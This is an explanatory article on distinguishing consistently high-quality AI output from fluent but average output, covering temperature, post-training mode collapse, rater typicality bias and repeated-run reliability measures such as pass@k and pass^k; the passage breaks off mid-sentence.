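# Telling consistently good AI output from fluent but average output

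## Quality, fluency and consistency are three different things

People now use AI assistants, which run on large language models, to draft letters, write software and prepare tax returns. The quality of this work is hard to judge because nearly all of it reads well. Clear prose from a human writer is some evidence of care and knowledge, since a person who writes well about a subject has usually spent time on it. It is much weaker evidence from a language model, because a model can answer every request in confident, orderly paragraphs without producing anything better than ordinary work.

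Quality is how well an answer does what the task requires. A sum or a piece of software has a result that can be checked, but the best available standard for a legal memo or a short story is the judgment of experts in that kind of work. Fluency is how grammatical, coherent and easy to read a text is, regardless of how good its content is.

Researchers sometimes measure fluency by itself. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) scores it from 0 (word salad) to 4 (flawless prose), and its scoring instructions exclude factual content and relevance. Its sample sentence for a 4 is "The experiment yielded promising results, confirming the effectiveness of our approach." That sentence is generic enough to close almost any paper, and it would be just as fluent if the experiment had failed.

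Quality can also occur without fluency. A mathematician working in a third language may write a correct proof in broken sentences. Early versions of GPT often had the opposite fault, fluency without quality. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reprints a case in which someone asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The reply is fluent but doesn't answer the question.

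### How a language model produces an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be a word or part of one.) Jurafsky and Martin use the example "so long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the phrase and computes new probabilities for the next word, repeating this until it picks a special marker that ends the text. The user's request, or prompt, is the opening of the text, and the answer is its continuation.

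If the program always takes the most probable word, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, and the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* describes the resulting prose as generic and often quite repetitive. The alternative, sampling, draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up 44 times in a hundred. With plain sampling, each odd word is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that one turns up fairly often and spoils the sentence.

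The usual compromise is a setting known as the temperature. The network first computes a raw score for each word, and the program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the raw score of word $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. The four words in the example have raw scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At a temperature of 1, the top-scoring word, "all", keeps its probability of 0.44. At 0.5 its probability rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95, so the model nearly always picks it. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Whoever runs the model can therefore make its answers vary less by lowering the temperature, which adds no information to the model.

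The probabilities come from training. In the longest stage, developers have the model predict the next word across enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it after each wrong prediction. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. This explains the moon-landing reply, because on the web one exercise for explaining things to children is quite likely to follow another.

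Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, a stage called post-training. They train it on many thousands of requests paired with suitable responses. They also use preference data, which are records of the answer that people, or sometimes another model, chose from two or more. Training on these records raises the probability of the chosen answers and lowers that of the rejected ones. For mathematics and other tasks with a checkable result, developers can reward correct answers directly.

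Preference data record which of two answers was preferred, but not how far both fall short of an expert's. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook adapts an example from a real data set in which a user asks whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruit. The rejected answer is a bare "Yes." The chosen answer begins with an admission of ignorance, then falsely claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Jurafsky and Martin note that many chosen answers in such data sets are not very good, but that training on them seems to help as long as they are better than the rejected ones. This is a reasonable way to improve a weak model, but it may also pull the model towards typical answers.

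### Typicality, consistency and the quality ceiling

Typicality is how probable a text is under a model of ordinary writing. Typical text can be good or bad. The typical answer to "What is the capital of France?" is right, and a surprising one is almost certainly wrong. But a typical opening for a novel, or a typical proposal for a new line of research, is one that editors or referees have already seen. Typicality is also distinct from fluency. "The treaty tasted of pewter" is fluent English but very improbable, while a hurried text message full of mistakes is typical of its kind but not especially fluent.

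Consistency is the degree to which a model gives answers with the same meaning each time it runs the same task, even if the wording differs, as Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating LLM Consistency*. They had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of answers were, and found that the usual automatic measures of consistency mostly matched those ratings poorly. They also argue that consistency might help to predict accuracy but is a separate property.

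The last term is the quality ceiling, the highest quality a system's answers can reach under given conditions, however often it is run. These conditions include the prompt, the tools and the time allowed, and changing them may move the ceiling.

Suppose three AI systems each attempt the same task many times, and experts score every answer from 0 to 100. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean, and the last column assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

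| System | Mean score | Standard deviation | Range of about 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 3 | 54 to 66 |
| B | 60 | 12 | 36 to 84 |
| C | 85 | 3 | 79 to 91 |

A is steadily mediocre and C is steadily good, but their standard deviations are identical, so a test that measures only steadiness cannot distinguish them. An average cannot distinguish A from B, although the two would be very different to work with. About one in fifty of B's answers reaches 85, which is C's average, whereas A would almost never reach it. Someone who could recognise B's good answers might therefore find B useful. All three systems could be equally fluent, and a reader who saw one answer from each might well rate them by their prose.

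Some published measures of consistency give the same score to a model that always succeeds and one that always fails. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a test of models on code for cloud computing, defines consistency on a task as one minus the gap between the best and the worst attempt, so both models would get a perfect 1. The measure is harmless as long as average correctness is reported with it, as it is in that paper.

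*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports a real case similar to A and C. Riasat gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and asked each model ten times for the top 20 genes in a borderline group. A standard statistical program provided the reference list. Each model returned its own list unchanged on all ten runs. Riasat scored agreement with the reference as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no genes in common. Gemini scored 1.00, ChatGPT 0.14 and Claude 0.00.

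Claude's result needs some caution. It also scored zero on the much simpler task of listing every gene below a significance cut-off, and on another task it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, which may point to a fault in how the table reached the model. The study used a single data set, and the models are about a year old. Still, the contrast between Gemini and ChatGPT is enough to show that consistent output can be wrong, since both repeated their answers perfectly and only one was right.

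Consistency is still some evidence of correctness. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right, and finds that answers that recur more often across runs are more likely to be correct. But in 78 cases, 13.4% of all the wrong answers, a model had settled firmly on the wrong answer, and in nearly all of those it gave that answer on all 20 runs.

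Consistency seems to be least reliable as a sign of correctness on hard problems. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested agents, which are models that can take actions such as running a search. Consistent behaviour went with correct answers overall, but on the hardest questions, 52 of 61 consistent cases were marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 were actually correct but worded differently. Even after allowing for these, more than half of the consistent cases were wrong.

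### A correct answer that fell short

Outright error is only one way to fall short, and for capable systems it may not be the main one. *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), had professionals compare AI work with a human expert's work on realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Other experts then rated how serious the failure was on assignments where the model GPT-5 had lost. Roughly 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the new expert disagreed and preferred the model's version. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could use the work but the human had done it better, for instance by including helpful detail. GPT-5 is an old model by now, but newer models still produce work in this category.

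Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests built on professional tax work, provides an example. Surge AI sells evaluation and training services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing where models fall short. In the example, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Under US rules, a seller can generally exclude up to $250,000 of gain from her income if she owned the home and lived in it for at least 24 months of the five years before the sale (IRS, *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*).

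An AI agent checked both dates and correctly concluded that either would meet the residence requirement, but it did not mention that the five-year window moves with the sale date. If Anna sells at the end of August 2027, the window starts at the end of August 2022 and includes exactly 24 months of residence. Any later sale would leave her with fewer than 24 months, and she could lose the exclusion. A good adviser would have warned her, because property sales are sometimes delayed.

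Surge AI gave the task to two models, five times each. OpenAI's Astra missed the deadline every time and Anthropic's Opus caught it every time, so the two were equally consistent on this point, with opposite results. Five attempts is a small sample. A system that caught the deadline one time in three would still miss it in all five attempts about 13% of the time. Surge AI also chose this case to introduce its product. The omission is easy to confirm from the tax rule, though, and a client would struggle to notice this sort of fault because nothing in the answer is false.

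Complete work was also uncommon in the rest of the test. The leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed on 10.8% of its attempts. To pass, an answer had to meet at least 95% of the criteria that tax experts had written for the task, a standard strict enough that an answer like Anna's could be mostly right and still fail.

Someone deciding whether to trust such a system with Anna's taxes needs to know how consistent its answers are, how they compare with a competent adviser's, and how good they could be. The answers might improve, for example, with a prompt about risks as well as dates, or with a capable judge choosing among twenty attempts. Repeating the run tests only consistency, such as whether another run would have included the deadline. Judging how good the answers are takes someone who already knows about the August 2027 deadline or knows enough tax law to work it out. A poor answer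 to one prompt doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or the prompt failed to draw it out.

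## Why training pulls models towards typical answers

An assistant that gets the same open-ended request several times often gives nearly the same answer each time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, illustrate this with five requests for a joke about coffee, which all bring the same pun about a coffee that got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's answers to a few typical ones. (The mode of a distribution is its most probable value.)

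Base models give much more varied answers than finished assistants do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the difference using Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. Each copy answered the same prompts 16 times. By a measure that counts near-duplicates as one answer, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones, compared with about 1.8 for the finished assistants. Post-training therefore causes most of the narrowing, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms for it.

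### From raters' taste to a sharper model

Zhang and colleagues start with the people who supply preference data. Developers use this data to train a reward model, a second network that scores each answer. The gap between two answers' scores represents how often raters would prefer the higher-scoring one. Under the usual formula, a gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means raters would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

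The theory supposes that this score mixes usefulness with typicality:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is a possible answer to a given request, $r(y)$ is its score, and $u(y)$ is how useful it really is. The probability that the base model would give this answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, measures how typical it is. The logarithm of this probability is negative and gets closer to zero as the answer becomes more typical. The weight $\alpha$ is how strongly raters prefer typical text, so if $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher score. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the request, so it is the same for every answer and drops out later.

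Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores. Training for the score alone would push the model towards any odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the assistant's probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over its answers to the request. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of divergence. The reference is often the model from just before this stage, which has already had some post-training.

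This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) lays out the steps. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, a condition that enters the calculation through a multiplier $\lambda$. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

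Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". The last step is to put the two-part score in place of $r$. Its typicality term becomes $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is simply $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and this multiplies the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that is already there:

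$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is $1 + \alpha/\beta$.

If raters have no preference for typical text, $\alpha$ is 0, $\gamma$ is 1, and equally useful answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than 1 and shifts those proportions towards the answers that were already common.

Suppose a request has three equally good answers, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 2$, the probabilities squared are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives the new probabilities.

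| Answer | Base model | $\gamma = 2$ | $\gamma = 6.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

In the last column, the assistant gives answer A 97% of the time, although B and C are just as good. These values of $\gamma$ are illustrative. $\gamma$ is 2 whenever $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and 6.7 when $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1.

Raising probabilities to a power $\gamma$ has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but applies to whole answers instead of single words. A $\gamma$ of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. Because training builds this into the model, someone who runs an assistant at a temperature of 1 may still get sharpened answers.

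### Do raters favour typical text?

All of this depends on $\alpha$ being positive. Zhang and colleagues tested that on HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and computed how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They estimated how well the difference in probability predicted which answer raters had found more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

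The appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* restates the result as odds. For each standard deviation by which one answer is more typical than the other, the odds that raters find it more helpful rise by 42% to 47%. Training can amplify this mild preference because the optimum raises these odds to the power $1/\beta$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, odds of 1.42 become about 33.

However, the estimate can't go straight into the formula for $\gamma$, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a pair of 200-token answers, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale, which makes $\gamma$ about 1.03. Even an exponent this close to 1 can have a large effect on long answers, because their total probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude. But the test is better evidence for the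 direction of the effect than for any particular value of $\gamma$.

Zhang and colleagues explain raters' preference for typical answers with two ideas from psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things more after encountering them often. Processing fluency is how easily a reader takes something in, and people tend to judge easy material as truer and better. Both explanations seem plausible for raters who read a lot of text, but the regression can't confirm either because the ratings don't record why raters chose an answer.

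Raters may also prefer typical answers because those answers are sometimes better. Two answers can be equally correct while one of them is disorganised, skips a step or strays from the question. A base model may well give that one a lower probability, and a rater who marks it down is doing the job properly. The regression holds only correctness fixed, so $\alpha$ combines any bias towards typicality with any real merit that accompanies it. Holding clarity, completeness and length fixed as well would help to separate the two.

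The relation between typicality and quality is probably not linear, although the theory assumes it is. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the probability range. Text is often garbled when it is very improbable and dull when it is very probable. If the less typical answers in HelpSteer were mostly garbled, raters were right to prefer the more typical ones. The harm would come later, when training gives the same bonus to answers that are already ordinary and makes them duller.

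Zhang and colleagues also tested five smaller base models on four preference data sets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weak evidence of bias, since the answers in each pair were not matched for correctness and one of the data sets records GPT-4's choices instead of people's. The HelpSteer result is stronger evidence. It makes it quite likely that raters prefer typical text, but it doesn't show how much of that preference is a mistake.

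### Collapse without biased raters

Answers could narrow even if raters had no such taste. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) made this case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, before the typicality theory appeared. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model training described above. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other, and the reward model captures this exactly. A model that maximises only the reward will give the first answer every time.

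The penalty for leaving the base model reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the base model is neutral between the two answers, the formula for the optimum gives a split of about 60 to 40 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and 98 to 2 at a $\beta$ of 0.01. The penalty also carries over the base model's leanings. If the base model already favoured the first answer 70 to 30, the split at a $\beta$ of 0.1 would be about 78 to 22. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but vanish, preference collapse. It can happen even when the reward has no errors. Zhang and colleagues place the fault in the preference data, and both causes can affect the same model.

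GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, generalise the point by comparing any two answers at the optimum:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

When the penalty is weak, a small gap in reward becomes a large gap in probability. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 makes one answer about 22,000 times as likely as another that was equally probable in the base model. When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the base model writes an unusual correct proof a thousand times less often than the standard one, a reward for correctness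 makes both more likely but leaves the unusual proof a thousand times rarer.

Actual training may not preserve even that ratio. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), very small models, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, earned a reward only for valid output. With $\beta$ set to 0.02, an average of 99.6% of outputs were valid across eight random starting points, but the models had lost most of their variety. With other settings, the same models came much closer to the intended spread of answers, though under one of those settings only 43% of outputs were valid.

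*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only a counterweight that developers have to tune. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training language models on checkable tasks often makes them more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts.

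### Learning from narrow examples

Supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, uses no reward, yet in Olmo 3 it reduced variety more than the later stages did. Karouzos and colleagues followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of the model and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

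| Version | Example answers | Preference data | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models. It lost most of its variety before it saw any preference data, so typicality bias in that data can't be the direct cause of that loss. Some bias may have come from the two teacher models, which had been through post-training of their own. The Instruct version learned from a wider set of sources and lost more of its variety at the preference stage, which fits the typicality account better. But GPT models rather than human raters judged some of its preference pairs. Instruct also started from Think's fine-tuned copy, so the two versions are not independent.

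Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the Think version's step-by-step reasoning to see whether that format was causing the loss of variety. Accuracy fell on hard tasks and the variety didn't come back. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, may also contribute. The Zhang and Karouzos papers both cite work by Yun and others linking these templates to a loss of diversity.

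Making a model larger doesn't solve the problem. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base models and assistants from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on stories beginning "Once upon a time". Larger base models wrote stories that varied more in features such as setting, genre and character, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. This is probably because a larger model fits its example answers more closely, including their narrow range of subjects. In a controlled test, Springer and colleagues trained models on stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and models trained on more varied stories produced more varied output.

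By the same logic, varied examples should widen a model's answers, and Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that they can. Their measure is the collision ratio $R$, the chance that two of the model's answers match divided by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 is human-level variety, and a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices. Averaged over repeated training runs, the ratio breaks down as follows:

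$$\mathbb{E}[R] - 1 = \frac{\text{variance} + \text{squared bias} + 2\,p \cdot b}{C(p)}$$

$C(p)$ is the chance that two human answers match, $p$ is the list of human probabilities, and $b$ is the model's average error on each probability. The variance is how much the model's probabilities change from one training run to the next, and it can only increase repetition. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but half of the training runs learn odds of 60 to 40 and the rest learn 40 to 60. The learned odds are right on average, yet two answers from the same model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Squared bias also adds to repetition. The last term, which depends on both $p$ and $b$, can increase or reduce repetition, and it is negative when the model gives too little probability to common answers. A fitted model can therefore end up with too little variety or too much.

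Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes made the ratios worse, and one model's rose from close to 1 to 2.22 before recovering. This is good evidence that imitation doesn't have to narrow a model. It isn't direct evidence about quality, because a model can match the variety of ordinary survey answers or ordinary code without ever producing an excellent answer or program.

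### What the training remedies achieved

The simplest remedy would be to skip the training stages that reduce variety. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 went straight from base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of their variety, but they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Most proposals therefore keep the stages and change what they reward.

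GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the base model rarely gives. Two answers end up equally likely when $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same for both. In the example with three equally good answers and a $\beta$ of 0.1, answer C needs a bonus of about 0.09 to become as common as A. In the typicality theory's terms, the bonus works like a negative $\alpha$ that cancels $\beta$, which makes $\gamma$ zero. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method depends on a reward that is high for good answers, so unusual work would not get the bonus if the reward model was trained on ratings from people who overlook such work.

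*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes a related change, dividing the reward for an outcome by its current probability. Outcomes then settle at frequencies proportional to their reward. The earlier remedy from Xiao and colleagues adds a term that favours more varied outputs. It brought two models that are now old 29% and 41% closer to the preferences in the reward model.

Springer and colleagues intervene much earlier, by putting short tags for details such as topic, place and characters before passages of the original training text. The base model then learns to choose a subject before writing about it. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to write the response but doesn't change how it chooses tags. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary assistant. Average scores on standard tests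 were almost identical, at 62.3% and 62.4%.

This remedy isn't available for most existing models, because the benefit largely disappeared when the original training text had no tags. Variety also has limited value by itself, as the sample stories illustrate. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a story about a girl named Alice with "a heart as vast as the ocean". The tagged model's story, set in Baghdad, is less familiar but hard to follow.

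In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) study a narrower case, in which the right spread of answers is known. They asked a small Qwen model to flip a coin that should come up heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, although it could usually describe such distributions correctly. The best method without training removed only 19% of the error across their tests. They then trained the model on groups of its own answers, giving each answer credit according to how far its target frequency exceeded its frequency among the others. This took one to three GPU-hours and lowered the coin's probability of heads to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. Nobody knows the target frequencies for a story or a research proposal, so the method can't be applied directly to those tasks.

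### When sharpening helps and when it costs quality

Sharpening helps when a task has one right answer and the model already favours it. On the school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 base model was right on 56% of single attempts and the Think version on 93%. Given 16 attempts, both found the right answer at least once on 94% to 97% of the problems, so training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

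In the earlier example, a $\gamma$ of 6.7 raises accuracy from 50% to 97% if A is the only correct answer, but lowers it from 30% to 3% if B is. Karouzos and colleagues saw a case like the second on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. For every model they tested, taking the most frequent of 16 answers did worse than taking a single answer, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception.

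Sometimes a model's answers become less varied just because fewer of them are wrong. To separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues looked at those alone. That narrowing accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

Average quality falls most when many answers are acceptable and the best are rare. Suppose that experts would score answers A, B and C at 60, 70 and 90, but the raters who supplied the preference data saw no difference between them. The base model's average score is 69. It falls to about 65 with a $\gamma$ of 2 and to 60 with a $\gamma$ of 6.7. Someone who asks the base model ten times has an 89% chance of seeing answer C at least once. With a $\gamma$ of 6.7 that chance is 2%, and the model looks consistent because it gives answer A almost every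 time.

Raters can offset this if they clearly notice that C is better. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and no typicality bias, C becomes as common as A if raters prefer it on merit about 52% of the time. With a typicality bias $\alpha$ of 0.57, the figure rises to 65%. Expert raters might reach 65% when the improvement is striking, but would probably fall short when the better answer differs by only one well-chosen detail.

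Creative writing shows both effects. Stories from Olmo 3's finished assistants beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons and were about 63% less varied. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, may be biased towards typical prose, but a margin that wide surely includes some real improvement, since base models often ramble. The comparison used ordinary attempts, though, so it doesn't show whether the assistants can still write a story as good as the base model's rare best.

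## What repeated runs reveal and what they miss

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether it is better or worse than a model's usual work, so evaluators often give a model the same task several times. The repeated runs show how often the model succeeds and how much its work varies, but they are weaker evidence of quality than people tend to assume.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

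Two measures are common for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, they are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a pass@8 above 99.999% and a pass^8 of 17%.

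In practice nobody knows $p$. Evaluators run the task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs would have passed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. For a test with many tasks, the overall result is the average over the tasks.

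The two measures can differ widely. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a test of everyday work on a computer desktop. Its pass@10 was about 78% and its pass^10 about 36%, so it solved about 36% of the tasks every time, 42% only some of the time, and 22% never.

Which figure matters depends on what happens to the failed attempts. If a program can check each attempt, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language, one success in ten may be enough. An airline's AI gets one attempt at a customer's refund request, so the airline would care much more about pass^k.

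### Eight successes in ten trials

pass^k is easy to misread when there are few runs. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, a system for testing agents on simulated customers, give the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one of them contains nothing but successes, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Agarwal and colleagues read this as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 0.8, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%.

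The 2.2% estimate is arithmetically correct. The formula is unbiased, so its results average out to the true pass^8 over many experiments of ten runs each. But any one experiment can be far off, as the possible results for an agent with a true success rate of 0.8 show.

| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
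| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |

The weighted average of the last column is 17%, but much of it comes from the rare experiments in which all ten runs succeed. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 17% for eight successes, but over many experiments it averages about 29%, which is too high.

Ten runs are far too few to estimate pass^8 for a single task, whatever formula is used. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94% (a 95% interval), and so with a pass^8 from 0.3% to 63%. An average over many tasks is more reliable, because the errors on single tasks partly cancel.

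Even 16 runs give coarse results. Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times for each pairing of task and simulated personality. When the task was to check whether a payment was eligible for a refund, the agent's estimated pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 depending on the personality. With 16 runs, 0.50 means one failure and 0.23 means two, so one additional failed run accounts for the whole range.

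### How a hopeless agent earns a perfect score

pass^k at least falls when an agent does badly. Measures of consistency alone need not, and the outcome-consistency formula of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, shows why:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

$T$ is the number of tasks, $p_1$ is the share of runs that succeed on the first task, $p_2$ is the share on the second, and so on. The expression comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$.

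| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 |

An agent that fails every attempt at every task gets a perfect score of 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' measure, as it would on the SWE-InfraBench measure in the first section. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets 0.36, the same as one that succeeds 20% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be separate from accuracy and report accuracy beside it.

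The formula can also give an agent a lower consistency score after it improves. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 60%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0.04. A weak agent has to pass through middling success rates, where its results are unpredictable, before it becomes reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong reference answers, in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword each task in five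 ways, and they tested the agents with tool failures and changed data formats.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own success. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways.

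The formula may partly explain this result. Smaller models probably have more tasks that they fail on every run, and the formula counts each of those tasks as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues noticed this effect on GAIA's hardest tasks, where some models became more consistent, probably because they failed so regularly. This effect doesn't explain the whole result, since even the best models often solved a task on one run and failed it on another.

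Robustness to rewording was uneven. The measure is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1:

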